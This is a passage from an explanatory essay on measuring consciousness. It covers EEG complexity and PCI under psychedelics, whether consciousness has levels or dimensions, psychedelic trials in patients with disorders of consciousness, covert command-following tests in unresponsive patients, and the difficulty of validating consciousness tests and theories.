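Random activity can raise Lempel–Ziv complexity much more easily than PCI, so it is useful to measure both in the same people. In *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses*, Farnes, Juel and colleagues (2020) did this with ten volunteers before and during a low-dose infusion of ketamine. The volunteers' average PCI was 0.53 before the drug and 0.55 during it, a difference well within chance, but the complexity of their ongoing EEG rose.

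The result doesn't rule out a modest increase in PCI. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true rise could be up to about 0.07, nearly a third of the range that Casali's team found among healthy people awake. The researchers also recruited 34 people but kept only those who tolerated the procedure and responded strongly to the pulse.

Ort, Smallridge and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test with psilocybin in *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*. The 22 people in their analysis took the drug on one day and a placebo on another, in random order, and neither they nor the researchers were told which was which. Neither PCI nor PCI-ST changed reliably at any of the three places the researchers stimulated. Psilocybin increased the complexity of the ongoing EEG across the whole scalp when participants had their eyes closed, but not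 reliably when their eyes were open.

Ort and colleagues measured PCI only with eyes open, and the ongoing score did not rise reliably in that condition either, which weakens the contrast between the two measures. The contrast is clearer in the ketamine study, where the ongoing score rose whether people's eyes were open or closed.

Farnes and colleagues suggest that PCI reflects the brain's capacity for consciousness, while the complexity of ongoing activity reflects how rich the experience is. Their own results give the second idea little support. Across ratings on 11 scales, only anxiety correlated significantly with brain scores. People who reported more complex imagery tended to have smaller rises in complexity with their eyes closed, though that could be chance. Ort and colleagues found no correlation as strong as 0.5 between any complexity score and any rating. The sleep studies described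 earlier also count against the second idea, because complexity did not distinguish dreamers from people who reported no experience.

### Eyes, muscles, alertness and guessing

Closing the eyes strengthens alpha waves, and in the ketamine study closing them changed complexity about twice as much as the drug did. Ort and colleagues found that closing the eyes lowered complexity on placebo but not on psilocybin. Psilocybin may therefore have raised the eyes-closed score mainly by removing the alpha waves that normally lower it. When the researchers corrected for the strength of each frequency, the increase remained at only a few scattered electrodes.

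Schartner and colleagues saw leftover muscle activity in the LSD recordings, so they removed everything above 30 hertz from all their data before calculating complexity. The increases in complexity remained, so muscle activity is unlikely to explain the whole effect, although muscles also produce some activity below 30 hertz.

Psychedelics might also raise the score by making people more alert. The best evidence against this comes from comparisons with stimulants. *The entropic brain today* (Carhart-Harris, 2026) describes a study in which complexity rose with the dose of LSD, up to 26 micrograms, but did not rise significantly with the stimulant methamphetamine. In another study, psilocybin increased an fMRI measure of disorder, but the stimulant methylphenidate did not.

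Participants can usually tell a psychedelic from a placebo, which weakens double-blind designs. Ort and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. In the DMT study, everyone had the placebo on the first visit and the drug on the second. Knowing they have taken a drug could raise people's ratings or make them tense or restless. It is harder to see how this knowledge could greatly increase complexity without changing PCI.

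### Replications and failures

Robin Carhart-Harris has proposed since 2014 that the disorder, or entropy, of brain activity tracks how expansive an experience feels. By his count in 2026, the 2017 result had been repeated in two EEG studies with DMT, at least one with LSD, at least three with psilocybin and at least four with low-dose ketamine. He helped run the LSD, psilocybin and DMT studies described above, so his count is not independent. But the second DMT study, *Human brain effects of DMT assessed via EEG-fMRI*, found higher complexity on DMT than on placebo, and larger increases when people rated the experience as more intense.

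He also lists contrary and mixed results. Two studies with low doses of psilocybin found no increase in the complexity of brain activity, but participants hardly felt the drug. A low dose of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, reduced complexity in people. With THC, the main psychoactive ingredient of cannabis, complexity rose with the dose in one study but did not rise significantly in another.

Brain scan results are less consistent. *Multi-metric evaluations of acute psychedelic effects on fMRI brain entropy* finds that one Lempel–Ziv measure had a weak to moderate association with the drugs' effects. But in public data from the study that introduced this measure, neither LSD nor psilocybin had a significant effect on it. Carhart-Harris replies that fMRI is too slow to detect disorder over time and that researchers should measure disorder across space instead. He may be right, but the more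 freely researchers can set aside measures that don't rise, the harder his hypothesis is to disprove.

### The case for one scale

The complexity of brain activity is low in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics, near its waking level in REM sleep, and above that level on LSD. A single scale of consciousness explains this order simply. It also fits people's descriptions of psychedelic experiences as an expansion of consciousness, and researchers can test its predictions with drugs they have not yet studied.

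Carhart-Harris defends a narrow version of this view. He accepts that consciousness has many dimensions and claims only that entropy tracks one of them, which he calls its felt breadth. In his view, someone on LSD could therefore score above normal while thinking less clearly. Schartner and colleagues placed the psychedelic state above ordinary waking on a scale of signal diversity, but warned against casually calling it a higher level of consciousness.

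Some evidence fits even the narrow version poorly. Carhart-Harris cites animal studies in which ketamine raised entropy at low doses and lowered it at anaesthetic doses, and he interprets the drop as a sign that the animals lost consciousness. But people often dream vividly on anaesthetic doses of ketamine. If animals do too, their entropy fell while their experience remained rich.

Ordinary perception raises a similar problem. *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity* describes a study in which the EEG was more regular when people looked at pictures than when they rested, yet looking at a picture does not obviously narrow experience. Carhart-Harris lists panic, mania and awe as high-entropy states, but many people would say that panic narrows experience.

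### The case for several dimensions

The philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen challenged the idea of levels of consciousness in 2016, and Bayne and Olivia Carter applied the challenge to psychedelics in 2018. *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness* (Scott and Carhart-Harris, 2019) reports that the critics propose describing consciousness along several dimensions, covering sensory, emotional, cognitive and behavioural capacities, so a state can be high on one and low on another. Schartner and colleagues mention one such dimension, how deeply someone grasps a scene. For example, a person might see only an object's colour, or also see what it is for.

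Psychedelics seem to raise some aspects of consciousness while lowering others. In Ort's study, psilocybin increased ratings of both imagery and impaired thinking. Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that someone on psilocybin has a vividness of 9 and a clarity of thought of 3, while a sober person has 5 and 8. If both count equally, the sober person scores higher, 13 to 12. If vividness counts double, the person on psilocybin scores higher, 21 to 18. Without a reason to prefer one weighting, the question of who is more conscious has no answer.

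The sense of self may have to be measured along more than one dimension. *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* distinguishes the story people tell about who they are from the feeling of being a self in a body, and argues that drugs and meditation can disturb one more than the other.

Defenders of a single scale can reply that clear thinking is a mental ability, not a part of consciousness, so losing it does not make anyone less conscious. They could say the same of attention and perhaps of the sense of self. Scott and Carhart-Harris also object that nobody has specified the dimensions in enough detail to connect them with brain measures. A theory can also include both the amount and the structure of consciousness. *Restructuring consciousness* (Gallimore, 2015) uses integrated information theory to treat the effects of psychedelics on each separately.

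The drug data support the idea that consciousness has several dimensions, though only moderately. Complexity of ongoing activity and PCI both fall in deep sleep and under propofol, but under low-dose ketamine complexity rose while PCI did not change detectably. Either the two measure different things, or they measure the same thing and PCI stops rising near the waking level. Neither explanation supports reading a high complexity score as extra consciousness. The data also don't show what the dimensions are, because people's ratings of their experience have not correlated consistently with any score.

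### Psychedelics for unresponsive patients

Scott and Carhart-Harris proposed testing the hypothesis in patients who are unresponsive or minimally conscious after brain injury. Brain complexity is low in many of these patients, and psilocybin raises it in healthy people, so the drug might make the patients more aware. The researchers suggested trying it first in sedated healthy volunteers.

The patients cannot consent, and the drug could frighten them. If it did make a patient more aware, they might also become more aware of their disability. Scott and Carhart-Harris argue that careful preparation and having familiar carers present would reduce the danger, and that refusing all research would leave patients without better treatments.

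No controlled trial of psychedelics in patients with disorders of consciousness has reported results. *Pharmacological treatments in disorders of consciousness* (Saleh, Seyfzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found published results for only four patients, three given low-dose ketamine and one given psilocybin. Brain complexity increased overall, but the patients' behaviour did not improve on a standard bedside scale. The woman given psilocybin, who was minimally conscious, lifted both legs, though, which nobody had seen her do before.

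In 2019 Scott and Carhart-Harris wrote that a rise in complexity without a rise in awareness would negate their hypothesis. In 2026 Carhart-Harris suggested that the woman's experience might have become richer without any improvement in what she could do. That is possible, but then unchanged behaviour no longer counts against the hypothesis, and without a report from the patient, the only evidence of richer experience would be the complexity score.

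In a larger study in Copenhagen, described in *Stimulating consciousness recovery after acute brain injury with psilocybin and apomorphine*, Eigenbrodt, Laigaard and colleagues are giving comatose patients in intensive care up to 25 milligrams of psilocybin, followed by apomorphine, which acts on the dopamine system and is meant to increase arousal. By January 2026 they had enrolled 53 of a planned 80 patients. The study is designed to assess safety. Every patient receives both drugs, and some people recover from coma without treatment, so the researchers will not be able to tell whether the drugs helped any patients who wake.

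## Looking for awareness in patients who cannot respond

When brain-injured patients cannot describe their experience, doctors have to judge awareness from behavior. This is unreliable if the injury has also damaged the ability to move, speak or understand. Since 2006, researchers have asked such patients to respond with brain activity instead, and some patients whom doctors had considered unaware have done so.

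### Coma, unresponsive wakefulness and minimal consciousness

A patient in a coma is neither awake nor aware, and their eyes stay closed. In unresponsive wakefulness, also called the vegetative state, the eyes open again but there is still no sign of awareness. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) notes that these patients may yawn, grimace or cry, which many doctors regard as reflexes. In the minimally conscious state, signs of awareness come and go. *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) divides this state into "minus", for signs that don't involve language, and "plus", for signs that do.

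Specialists usually assign these diagnoses with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. The examiner tests hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal, and gives a total score from 0 to 23. The diagnosis depends on which behaviours the patient shows, not on the total.

| Diagnosis | What the examiner sees |
|---|---|
| Coma | Closed eyes and no sign of awareness |
| Unresponsive wakefulness | Open eyes at times, but only reflexes, such as startling at a noise or pulling a limb away from pain |
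| Minimally conscious, minus | Eyes that fix on or follow an object, or a hand that moves to a painful spot |
| Minimally conscious, plus | Some obeyed commands or intelligible words |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | Correct use of everyday objects, or reliable answers to simple questions |

The examiner has to see a response more than once. For example, a patient asked to move a hand has to do so on at least three of four tries.

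### Signs that ward staff missed

Many hospitals have relied on the impressions of ward staff instead. Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state*, compared the two approaches in 103 patients in Belgium. Doctors, nurses and therapists first agreed on a diagnosis from their daily observations, or recorded it as uncertain if anyone disagreed. A researcher then examined each patient once with the scale.

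The researchers found signs of awareness in 18 (41%) of the 44 patients whom staff had unanimously diagnosed as vegetative, and in 16 of the 18 patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. Studies from the 1990s, before doctors had agreed on criteria for the minimally conscious state, had found similar error rates of 37–43%.

The researchers knew the staff's diagnosis before they examined a patient, so they may have interpreted doubtful movements generously. The rule about repeated responses limits this problem. They may also have missed some signs, because awareness fluctuates and they saw each patient only once.

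Staff most often missed purposeful eye movement, which was the only sign in 8 of the 18 patients. Blindsight suggests that eye movements are weaker evidence of experience than obeying a command. In four other patients the only sign was a response to a command, and another four showed several signs, which may have included one. Staff had therefore missed some sign in 41% of the patients diagnosed as vegetative, but had missed a response to a command in between 9% and 18%.

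### Obeying without moving

Even a careful examiner will find no sign of awareness if the patient's muscles don't respond. In covert command following, a patient obeys an instruction with brain activity alone. Patients who can do this but don't respond to commands at the bedside have what doctors call cognitive motor dissociation.

In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012) tested a 38-year-old man whom doctors had repeatedly diagnosed as vegetative in the 12 years since a road accident. The researchers had examined him eight times in the previous three months and seen only reflexes.

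He heard one of three instructions through earphones: try to move his right hand, try to move his left hand, or relax. Each instruction lasted two seconds, followed by four to seven seconds of silence. The researchers gave 180 instructions in an unpredictable order, so he could not respond correctly by following a rhythm.

The researchers looked for a signal that healthy people produce when they move a hand or plan to move it. Rhythms between about 7 and 30 hertz normally weaken over the side of the brain opposite the hand and strengthen over the same side. Four electrodes were enough to record this. After removing recordings spoilt by muscle activity, the researchers had 103 left.

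To test whether the recordings after "move" really differed from those after "relax", the researchers trained a program on nine tenths of the recordings, had it predict the instruction for the remaining tenth, and repeated this until it had done so for every recording. Its accuracy peaked just over a second after the instruction, when it distinguished "left hand" from "relax" 67% of the time.

A program scored at its best moment will do better than 50% by luck. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels 1,000 times, so that "left hand" and "relax" no longer matched what the man had heard, and recorded the program's best result each time. The real result counted only if fewer than 2.5% of the shuffled ones were as good. The result for the left hand passed this test, but the result for the right hand did not.

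Six healthy volunteers did the same task, and all of them showed the expected change in at least one hand. None of them showed it when they heard the same instructions but let their minds wander, so hearing the words alone was not enough to produce the signal. However, six people are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if a third of people produced one, there would be a 9% chance of seeing none in six. The volunteers also actually clenched their fists, so their results don't show what an attempt without movement looks like.

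### From one patient to 353

Adrian Owen and colleagues published the first such case in 2006, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. They asked a young woman diagnosed as vegetative to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through the rooms of her house. The two tasks activate different brain areas in healthy people, and her scans looked the same as theirs.

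In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and others reported on 54 patients, 23 of them vegetative and 31 minimally conscious. Five could produce the right brain activity on request. According to Hawkins, a more rigorous bedside examination then found signs of awareness in a patient who had seemed vegetative, so scanning had partly made up for a poor earlier examination.

The researchers asked one of the five to imagine playing tennis for "yes" and walking through his house for "no". *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* reports that he correctly answered five of six questions about his own life. For the sixth, his scan showed no clear activity of either kind. The chance of guessing five yes-or-no answers correctly is about 3%.

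Few intensive-care patients can safely go into a scanner. In 2019 the neurologist Jan Claassen and his colleagues at Columbia University used standard EEG with 104 patients who had recently suffered a brain injury and did not respond to commands. A recorded voice told them to keep opening and closing a hand, and later to stop. For 16 patients (15%), a program learnt to tell the EEG after one instruction from the EEG after the other.

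A year later, 7 of those 16 patients (44%) could manage for at least eight hours a day without a carer, compared with 12 of the 84 (14%) who had failed the test. Columbia University's *Vegetative Patients May Be More Aware Than We Knew* (2026) puts their chance of partial independence at about three times as high. Hawkins writes that it was over four times as likely, but that figure is the ratio of the odds (7 to 9 against 12 to 72). The difference suggests that the test detects a real feature of the brain. It does not show that the patients were conscious at the time, because a less damaged brain would recover better anyway.

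The largest study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), tested 353 adults with fMRI, EEG or both at six centres in several countries between 2006 and 2023. Patients were told, for example, to imagine opening and closing a hand, and then to stop 15 to 30 seconds later, as Mass General Brigham explains. They had to do this repeatedly over several minutes.

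| Study | Patients | Method | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen, 2006 | 1 vegetative | fMRI | 1 |
| Monti, 2010 | 54 vegetative or minimally conscious | fMRI | 5 (9%) |
| Claassen, 2019 | 104 unresponsive, in intensive care | EEG | 16 (15%) |
| Bodien and colleagues, 2024 | 241 with no response to commands | fMRI, EEG or both | 60 (25%) |

The 2024 figure of one in four covers all 241 patients, including the "minus" group, who already showed some awareness. Some people have wrongly summarised it as one in four vegetative patients. Based on the published percentages, about 140 of the 241 were vegetative or in a coma, and about 28 of these, or one in five, passed. About a third of the "minus" patients passed.

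We can't infer from these shares how common hidden awareness is in hospitals generally. The pass rate ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which recruited different patients and used different tasks. Many patients had lived for months after their injury and had reached a specialist centre, so they may have been in better condition than most. Patients who passed were also younger, with a median age of about 31, compared with 45 for those who failed.

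### Steering a tone

In these studies the patients never learnt whether their attempts had registered. Claassen's team has since built a system that lets patients hear the effect of their efforts, and reported on it in *Brain* in October 2026. Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) reprints Columbia's description. The researchers tested 41 unresponsive patients a few days after they entered hospital with a brain injury. Each patient heard a beeping tone through headphones, and a recorded voice asked them to change how often it beeped by trying to open and close their hands. A bedside computer analysed the EEG as it came in and adjusted the beeps. The voice encouraged patients when the beeps changed and congratulated them when they reached the target.

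After a short period of training, 13 of the 41 patients (32%) could control the tone (Lenz, 2026, *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken*). These 13 included every patient who had shown covert command following in a separate examination, and they were much more likely than the others to regain consciousness and independence later.

The pass rate was about twice that of the 2019 study. Patients may have done better because they could hear from the beeps when they were producing a clear signal. The new test may also be easier to pass by accident, since an EEG that drifts for some other reason would change the beeps too. Columbia's description is evidence against simple drift, because patients could both raise and lower the rate of the beeps. A stricter check would be to run the system while patients hear the same beeps and voice but are not asked to move. The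 study was small and took place at one hospital.

Patients cannot yet hold a conversation this way, but two beep rates could stand for "yes" and "no". Claassen hopes that patients will eventually tell doctors whether they are hungry or in pain. Implanted devices already help some paralysed people to communicate. Surgeons would be reluctant to implant a device within days of a severe brain injury, whereas intensive-care units already use EEG every day.

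### Patients who pass by mistake

A patient can pass such a test without following any instruction. In 2011 Cruse and colleagues reported that 3 of 16 vegetative patients had passed an EEG test in which they were asked to imagine squeezing their right hand or wiggling their toes. *A Feasibility Study of an Improved Procedure for Using EEG* gives the accuracy of the program that classified the recordings as 61–78%. Andrew Goldfine and colleagues reanalysed the recordings in 2013 and concluded that none of the three patients' results was statistically reliable.

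They objected that the original test had treated neighbouring recordings as independent. The patients had imagined the movements in blocks, with many hand trials in a row and then many toe trials. An EEG also changes slowly as a patient becomes drowsy or tenses a muscle. Recordings from one block therefore resemble one another and differ from those in the next, whatever the patient is imagining.

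For example, suppose a program correctly labels 61 of 100 recordings. If the recordings are independent, a program that guesses would do this well only about 2% of the time. But if they come from eight blocks, and all the recordings within a block rise and fall together, the result is more like getting at least five of eight guesses right, which happens by luck about 36% of the time.

Cruse and colleagues' 2012 test avoids most of this problem because it gave the instructions in an unpredictable order. The reanalysis removes the evidence that the three patients were aware but, like any failed test, doesn't show that they were unaware.

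Sounds and pictures can also change the EEG of a patient who isn't trying to do anything. *Effects of motor imagery brain-computer interface task on quantitative EEG features* describes a system that combined imagined movement with virtual reality and music. The paper acknowledges that the EEG changes in vegetative patients may largely have been responses to the sights and sounds, since the study didn't test anyone with the same scenes and music but without the instruction to imagine moving.

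Bodien and colleagues found that 60 of 241 unresponsive patients passed a test, and luck is unlikely to explain all of these passes. If all 241 had taken two tests, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, about 23 would have passed at least one by luck. The true number of lucky passes could be higher, because some patients made several attempts in a day and the researchers counted the best one.

### Conscious people who fail

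Failures are much more common. Before testing patients, the centres in the 2024 study tried their methods on groups of 5 to 16 healthy volunteers, and 70% to 100% of each group passed. The study also included 112 patients who could follow commands, speak intelligibly or do more at the bedside. Only 43 (38%) passed the scanner or EEG test, so it missed most of the patients who had already shown the examiner that they understood language.

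One reason is that the task is harder than squeezing a hand. A patient has to understand the instruction, remember it, keep imagining the movement for up to half a minute, then stop and start again. Cruse and colleagues estimated that patients in their 2011 task had to remember an instruction for up to 90 seconds. The researchers also set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false passes, so they miss more weak signals.

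fMRI and EEG also seldom identified the same patients. Agreement between them was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.02 to 0.04, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The two methods may pick up different abilities, or patients may have been more alert on one occasion than another.

Locked-in patients show more clearly that these tests can fail, because they are known to be conscious. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* describes a device that plays the words "yes" and "no" and uses EEG to detect which word the listener is attending to. It worked for 17 of 18 healthy people, but three patients with locked-in syndrome after a brainstem injury could not control it. Hawkins describes a patient who failed an fMRI test and later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

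### What a result is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of a group of unresponsive patients are aware, and that the test detects half of those who are and correctly rejects 95% of those who aren't. The table applies these assumptions to 2,000 patients.

| | Aware | Not aware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 250 | 75 | 325 |
| Fail | 250 | 1,425 | 1,675 |
| Total | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

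Of the 325 who pass, 250 are aware, so a pass raises the probability of awareness from 25% to 77%. Of the 1,675 who fail, another 250 are aware, so a failure lowers the probability only to 15%. A second failure would lower it to about 8% if the two results were independent. But a patient who is deaf or does not understand the language will fail every time, so repeating the test may add very little.

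The 25% in the example is the share of patients who are aware, not the share who passed, which was also 25% in the 2024 study. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a 25% pass rate would mean that about 44% of patients were aware. That figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate, because nobody knows the true specificity.

Doctors take a considerable risk if they stop treatment or withhold pain relief because a patient failed a test for awareness. Hawkins argues that they should presume all such patients are conscious, because treating an unconscious person as conscious does less harm than treating a conscious person as unconscious. She recommends considering pain relief whatever the test shows, while weighing it against the alertness patients need for rehabilitation. Her argument is persuasive for pain relief and for how people speak at the bedside, but it helps less in deciding whether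 to continue life support, because a conscious patient may be suffering.

Passing such a test also predicts recovery less reliably than families may hope. Hawkins cites evidence that about 60% of patients with covert command following don't regain partial independence, and that 15–30% never show that they have regained consciousness.

### Tests that ask nothing of the patient

Some patients may be aware but unable to concentrate on a task, so researchers have looked for brain responses that require no effort from the patient. They have tested responses to magnetic stimulation, sounds, stories and smells.

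The best-known sound test comes from Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues (2009). The patient hears tones in groups of five, most with four identical tones followed by a different one. The brain responds to the odd tone within about a fifth of a second, but it can also do so in sleep and in some comas, so the response is poor evidence of awareness.

Occasionally all five tones are the same, which breaks the pattern of the groups before it. A listener can notice this only by remembering several seconds of sound. Healthy people who had noticed the pattern produced a later wave, the P3b, when it was broken, but people who were busy with a visual task and could not describe the pattern did not.

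No-report experiments have since suggested that the P3b reflects the task more than the experience. In 2015 Athina Tzovara and colleagues found that the brains of 10 of 24 comatose patients detected the groups that broke the pattern, although the patients were sedated and cooled after a cardiac arrest. It seems more likely that the brain can detect such patterns without consciousness than that these patients were conscious, but the experiment can't rule out that they were.

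A response can also be missing in patients who are aware. For *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* (2020), Górska, Rupp and colleagues played sounds resembling rain or bubbling water that changed character partway through. In healthy people, the change produced a wave of brain activity over the top and back of the head, even when they were only listening. The wave disappeared in non-REM sleep, and the researchers found no significant wave in vegetative patients. They also found none in the minimally conscious group, which included seven people who had emerged from the minimally conscious state.

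Górska and colleagues then scored the complexity of the response to the sounds, much as PCI does for a magnetic pulse. This score did separate the vegetative patients and sleepers from the others. However, they assumed the sleepers were unconscious and did not wake them to ask.

Following a story is a harder test of understanding. Hawkins describes a 2005 study by Nicholas Schiff and colleagues in which minimally conscious patients heard relatives recount events from their lives. The patients' language areas responded much like those of healthy people, but did not respond in the same way to meaningless speech. In 2014 Lorina Naci and colleagues showed an Alfred Hitchcock film to people in a scanner. Activity in the frontal and parietal cortex rose and fell together across viewers, tracking how suspenseful they found the plot. One patient who had been unresponsive for 16 years showed a similar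 pattern.

A loud noise in the film could make everyone's auditory cortex respond at the same time, so the researchers relied on brain areas less directly involved in sensory processing. The match in those areas is good evidence that the patient's brain followed some of the plot. We know less about whether a brain can follow a plot unconsciously than about whether it can detect an odd tone unconsciously.

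The sniff test doesn't require language. People take a smaller sniff when something smells unpleasant, and Anat Arzi and colleagues (2020) measured the airflow through 43 patients' noses while presenting different smells. Every vegetative patient who adjusted their breathing to the smells later showed signs of consciousness. The test may help predict recovery. But healthy people also sniff less at bad smells while asleep, so the response doesn't require awareness of the surroundings.

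These tests give the patient no instructions, so any response could be automatic. In a test of command following, researchers can play the same sounds and change only what the person has agreed to do, as Cruse and colleagues did when they told volunteers to let their minds wander. If the signal appears only when the person is cooperating, the sounds alone cannot explain it. Passive tests may still find patients whom the harder tests miss, but a positive result should raise the probability of awareness less than one from a command-following test.

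### Obeying without experience

A sceptic can accept that a patient followed a command and still doubt that the patient experienced anything. Blindsight and sleepwalking may be cases of ability without experience, and perhaps an injured brain can similarly understand "imagine playing tennis" and produce the right activity while the person feels nothing. After Owen's study, critics suggested that the word "tennis" might set off the activity by itself.

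The length and timing of the response make that last suggestion unlikely. A word heard without awareness usually affects the brain for only a second or two. Patients who pass keep up the activity for 15 to 30 seconds, stop when told to and do it again. They also have to produce different activity for different instructions. Monti's patient chose between two kinds to answer yes or no, and hearing the word "tennis" could not have determined his answer.

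The more general doubt is harder to remove, because if an injury can separate some visual abilities from experience, it might do the same to understanding and obeying. But people with blindsight have limited abilities and respond when an experimenter makes them guess. Nobody has found a person who could follow new spoken instructions for several minutes, choose answers to questions and then truthfully say that they had experienced nothing. Even such a person might have forgotten the experience, as patients do after the isolated forearm test.

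Doctors accept a squeeze of the hand on request as evidence of awareness, but the sceptic's argument applies equally to that. Someone who feels nothing could in principle squeeze a hand too. Anyone who accepts the squeeze but rejects the same decision when it appears on an EEG needs to explain why moving a muscle matters, and the patient's paralysis doesn't explain it. The EEG evidence is less reliable in one respect, because a squeeze is easy to see, while a brain signal has to be detected with a statistical test that can go wrong.

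The sceptic might therefore insist on a report. A few patients have already answered questions in a scanner, and a system like Columbia's may allow many more to answer. Doctors could then ask a patient whether they are in pain. If the system read the answer correctly, doctors would have as much reason to believe a "yes" as if the patient had said it aloud.

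## Whether a test can be checked when there is nothing to check it against

The example with 2,000 unresponsive patients used invented figures for the test's sensitivity and specificity. Nobody has measured either in real patients, because that would require knowing which patients were aware. Some people conclude that measuring these figures is impossible.

### The argument that validation is impossible

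The argument has four premises:

1. To find out how often a test is right, researchers need people whose state they already know from some other source.
2. The only other source is what people report, or behaviour that researchers trust because it usually goes with reports.
3. Nobody can compare a report with the experience itself, and a missing report doesn't show that the experience was missing.
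4. Doctors and researchers need tests mainly for people who cannot report.

It seems to follow that nobody can find out how often a test is right about the people who need it.

The third premise is less of a problem than it appears. If conscious people pass a test more often than unconscious people do, then wrongly labelling some conscious people as unconscious doesn't make the test's specificity look better than it is, as with the forgotten dreams under propofol.

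This helps only with people who can report at some point, so the fourth premise remains. Bayne and colleagues consider three ways to move from testing people who report to testing people who don't. Researchers can extend a test that is already accepted, derive a test from a theory of consciousness, or treat consciousness as a natural phenomenon and gradually refine their tests and concepts of it.

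### Extending an accepted test

Covert command following is the best case for the first approach. Doctors accept that a patient who squeezes a hand on request is aware, and a patient who imagines playing tennis on request has done much the same thing without using any muscles. Doctors can therefore trust the new test for the same reason they trust the old one, and nobody has to estimate the new test's accuracy from scratch.

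However, this approach does not justify the old test of asking a patient to squeeze a hand. An absence seizure makes a person with epilepsy stare blankly for a few seconds, and some people still follow commands during one. Bayne and colleagues point out that these people seem to manage only well-practised actions, such as walking or clenching a fist, and may not be fully unconscious. If they are unconscious, a clenched fist is weaker evidence of consciousness than doctors assume. Imagining a tennis match for half a minute is not a well-practised action, so the brain test may be more reliable than the squeeze in this respect.

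Dreamers are conscious but seldom follow commands, so it is wrong to defend the old test by defining consciousness as the ability to follow commands.

The approach also cannot help with a test unlike any bedside examination doctors already use, such as the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. To justify PCI, researchers need either a theory or a comparison with people's reports of their experience.

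### Deriving a test from a theory

If we had a well-supported theory of what in the brain makes a person conscious, a test could look for that directly, whether or not the person can speak. Integrated information theory inspired PCI. The test that looks for a P3b wave when a pattern of tones breaks draws on global workspace theory. In that theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex plays a leading part.

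But researchers do not agree on a theory. Bayne and colleagues count at least 22 that scientists take seriously, and Cleeremans and colleagues cite a more inclusive review that found over 200 approaches. Most theories also describe adult human brains in such detail that it is unclear what they imply about anything else.

Testing a theory of consciousness can also be circular. Researchers judge a theory by whether it correctly predicts who is conscious, but for people who can't report their experiences, they would need a test to find out. If that test is justified by the same theory, neither can be used as evidence for the other. One reply is that researchers can check a theory on healthy adults alone and then apply it to everyone else. Bayne and colleagues doubt this, because the step from healthy adults to everyone else is what needs justifying.

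Experiments have seldom put theories of consciousness to a hard test, either. Cleeremans and colleagues report that only 35% of these experiments were designed in advance to test a theory's predictions, 7% tested more than one theory, and 15% ended up challenging a theory.

### Two theories and 256 volunteers

The largest attempt to do better is *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers agreed on the experiment, the predictions and the criteria for failure before the main analysis. Only the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

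The 256 participants watched for particular targets among faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 people with fMRI and recorded 102 with magnetoencephalography. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
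|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | Mainly at the back | Prefrontal cortex too | Both regions held the category, but prefrontal cortex held little about orientation and nothing about which individual object it was |
| What happens while the picture stays on? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Prefrontal cortex responds briefly when it appears and when it disappears | Category signals at the back lasted, but orientation signals faded; prefrontal cortex did not respond as predicted when the picture disappeared |
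| Which areas work in step? | Areas at the back, throughout | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | Neither, in the planned analysis |

In an unplanned analysis, Ferrante and colleagues found brief links between prefrontal and visual areas, as global workspace theory predicts. They gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

Even if one theory had clearly won, that would not have shown that a test for consciousness works. The participants all saw every picture clearly, so the experiment never compared a conscious person with an unconscious one. It tested the two theories' predictions about the content of experience, but a doctor needs to know whether a patient has any experience at all.

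The failures were also hard to attribute to one theory. Ferrante and colleagues note that some rival theories make the same prediction about the prefrontal cortex, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that the result is more informative about the measurements than about the theories. A protocol by Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, extends the comparison to monkeys and mice, whose brain cells researchers can record more directly but who cannot describe what they see.

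### What a success would have counted for

Supporters of both theories gave reasons to discount the failed predictions. Defenders of integrated information theory pointed out that only 12 of the implanted electrodes were over the early visual areas relevant to their prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading defender of the workspace theory, blamed its failures on electrode coverage and the coarseness of the signals, but still took the prefrontal response to the pictures' appearance as confirmation of the theory.

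Robert Chis-Ciure calls this pattern a one-way ratchet, because theorists credit a success to the whole theory but blame a failure on the equipment. *No Support Beyond Reach* (Chis-Ciure, 2026) proposes a new version of the Measure Centrality Index as a remedy. The original 2024 index ranked a measurement by how much of a theory would have to change if the prediction about it failed. In the new version, researchers must also state in advance which part of the theory each possible result would count for or against. A success can then count only for the parts that a matching failure would have counted against.

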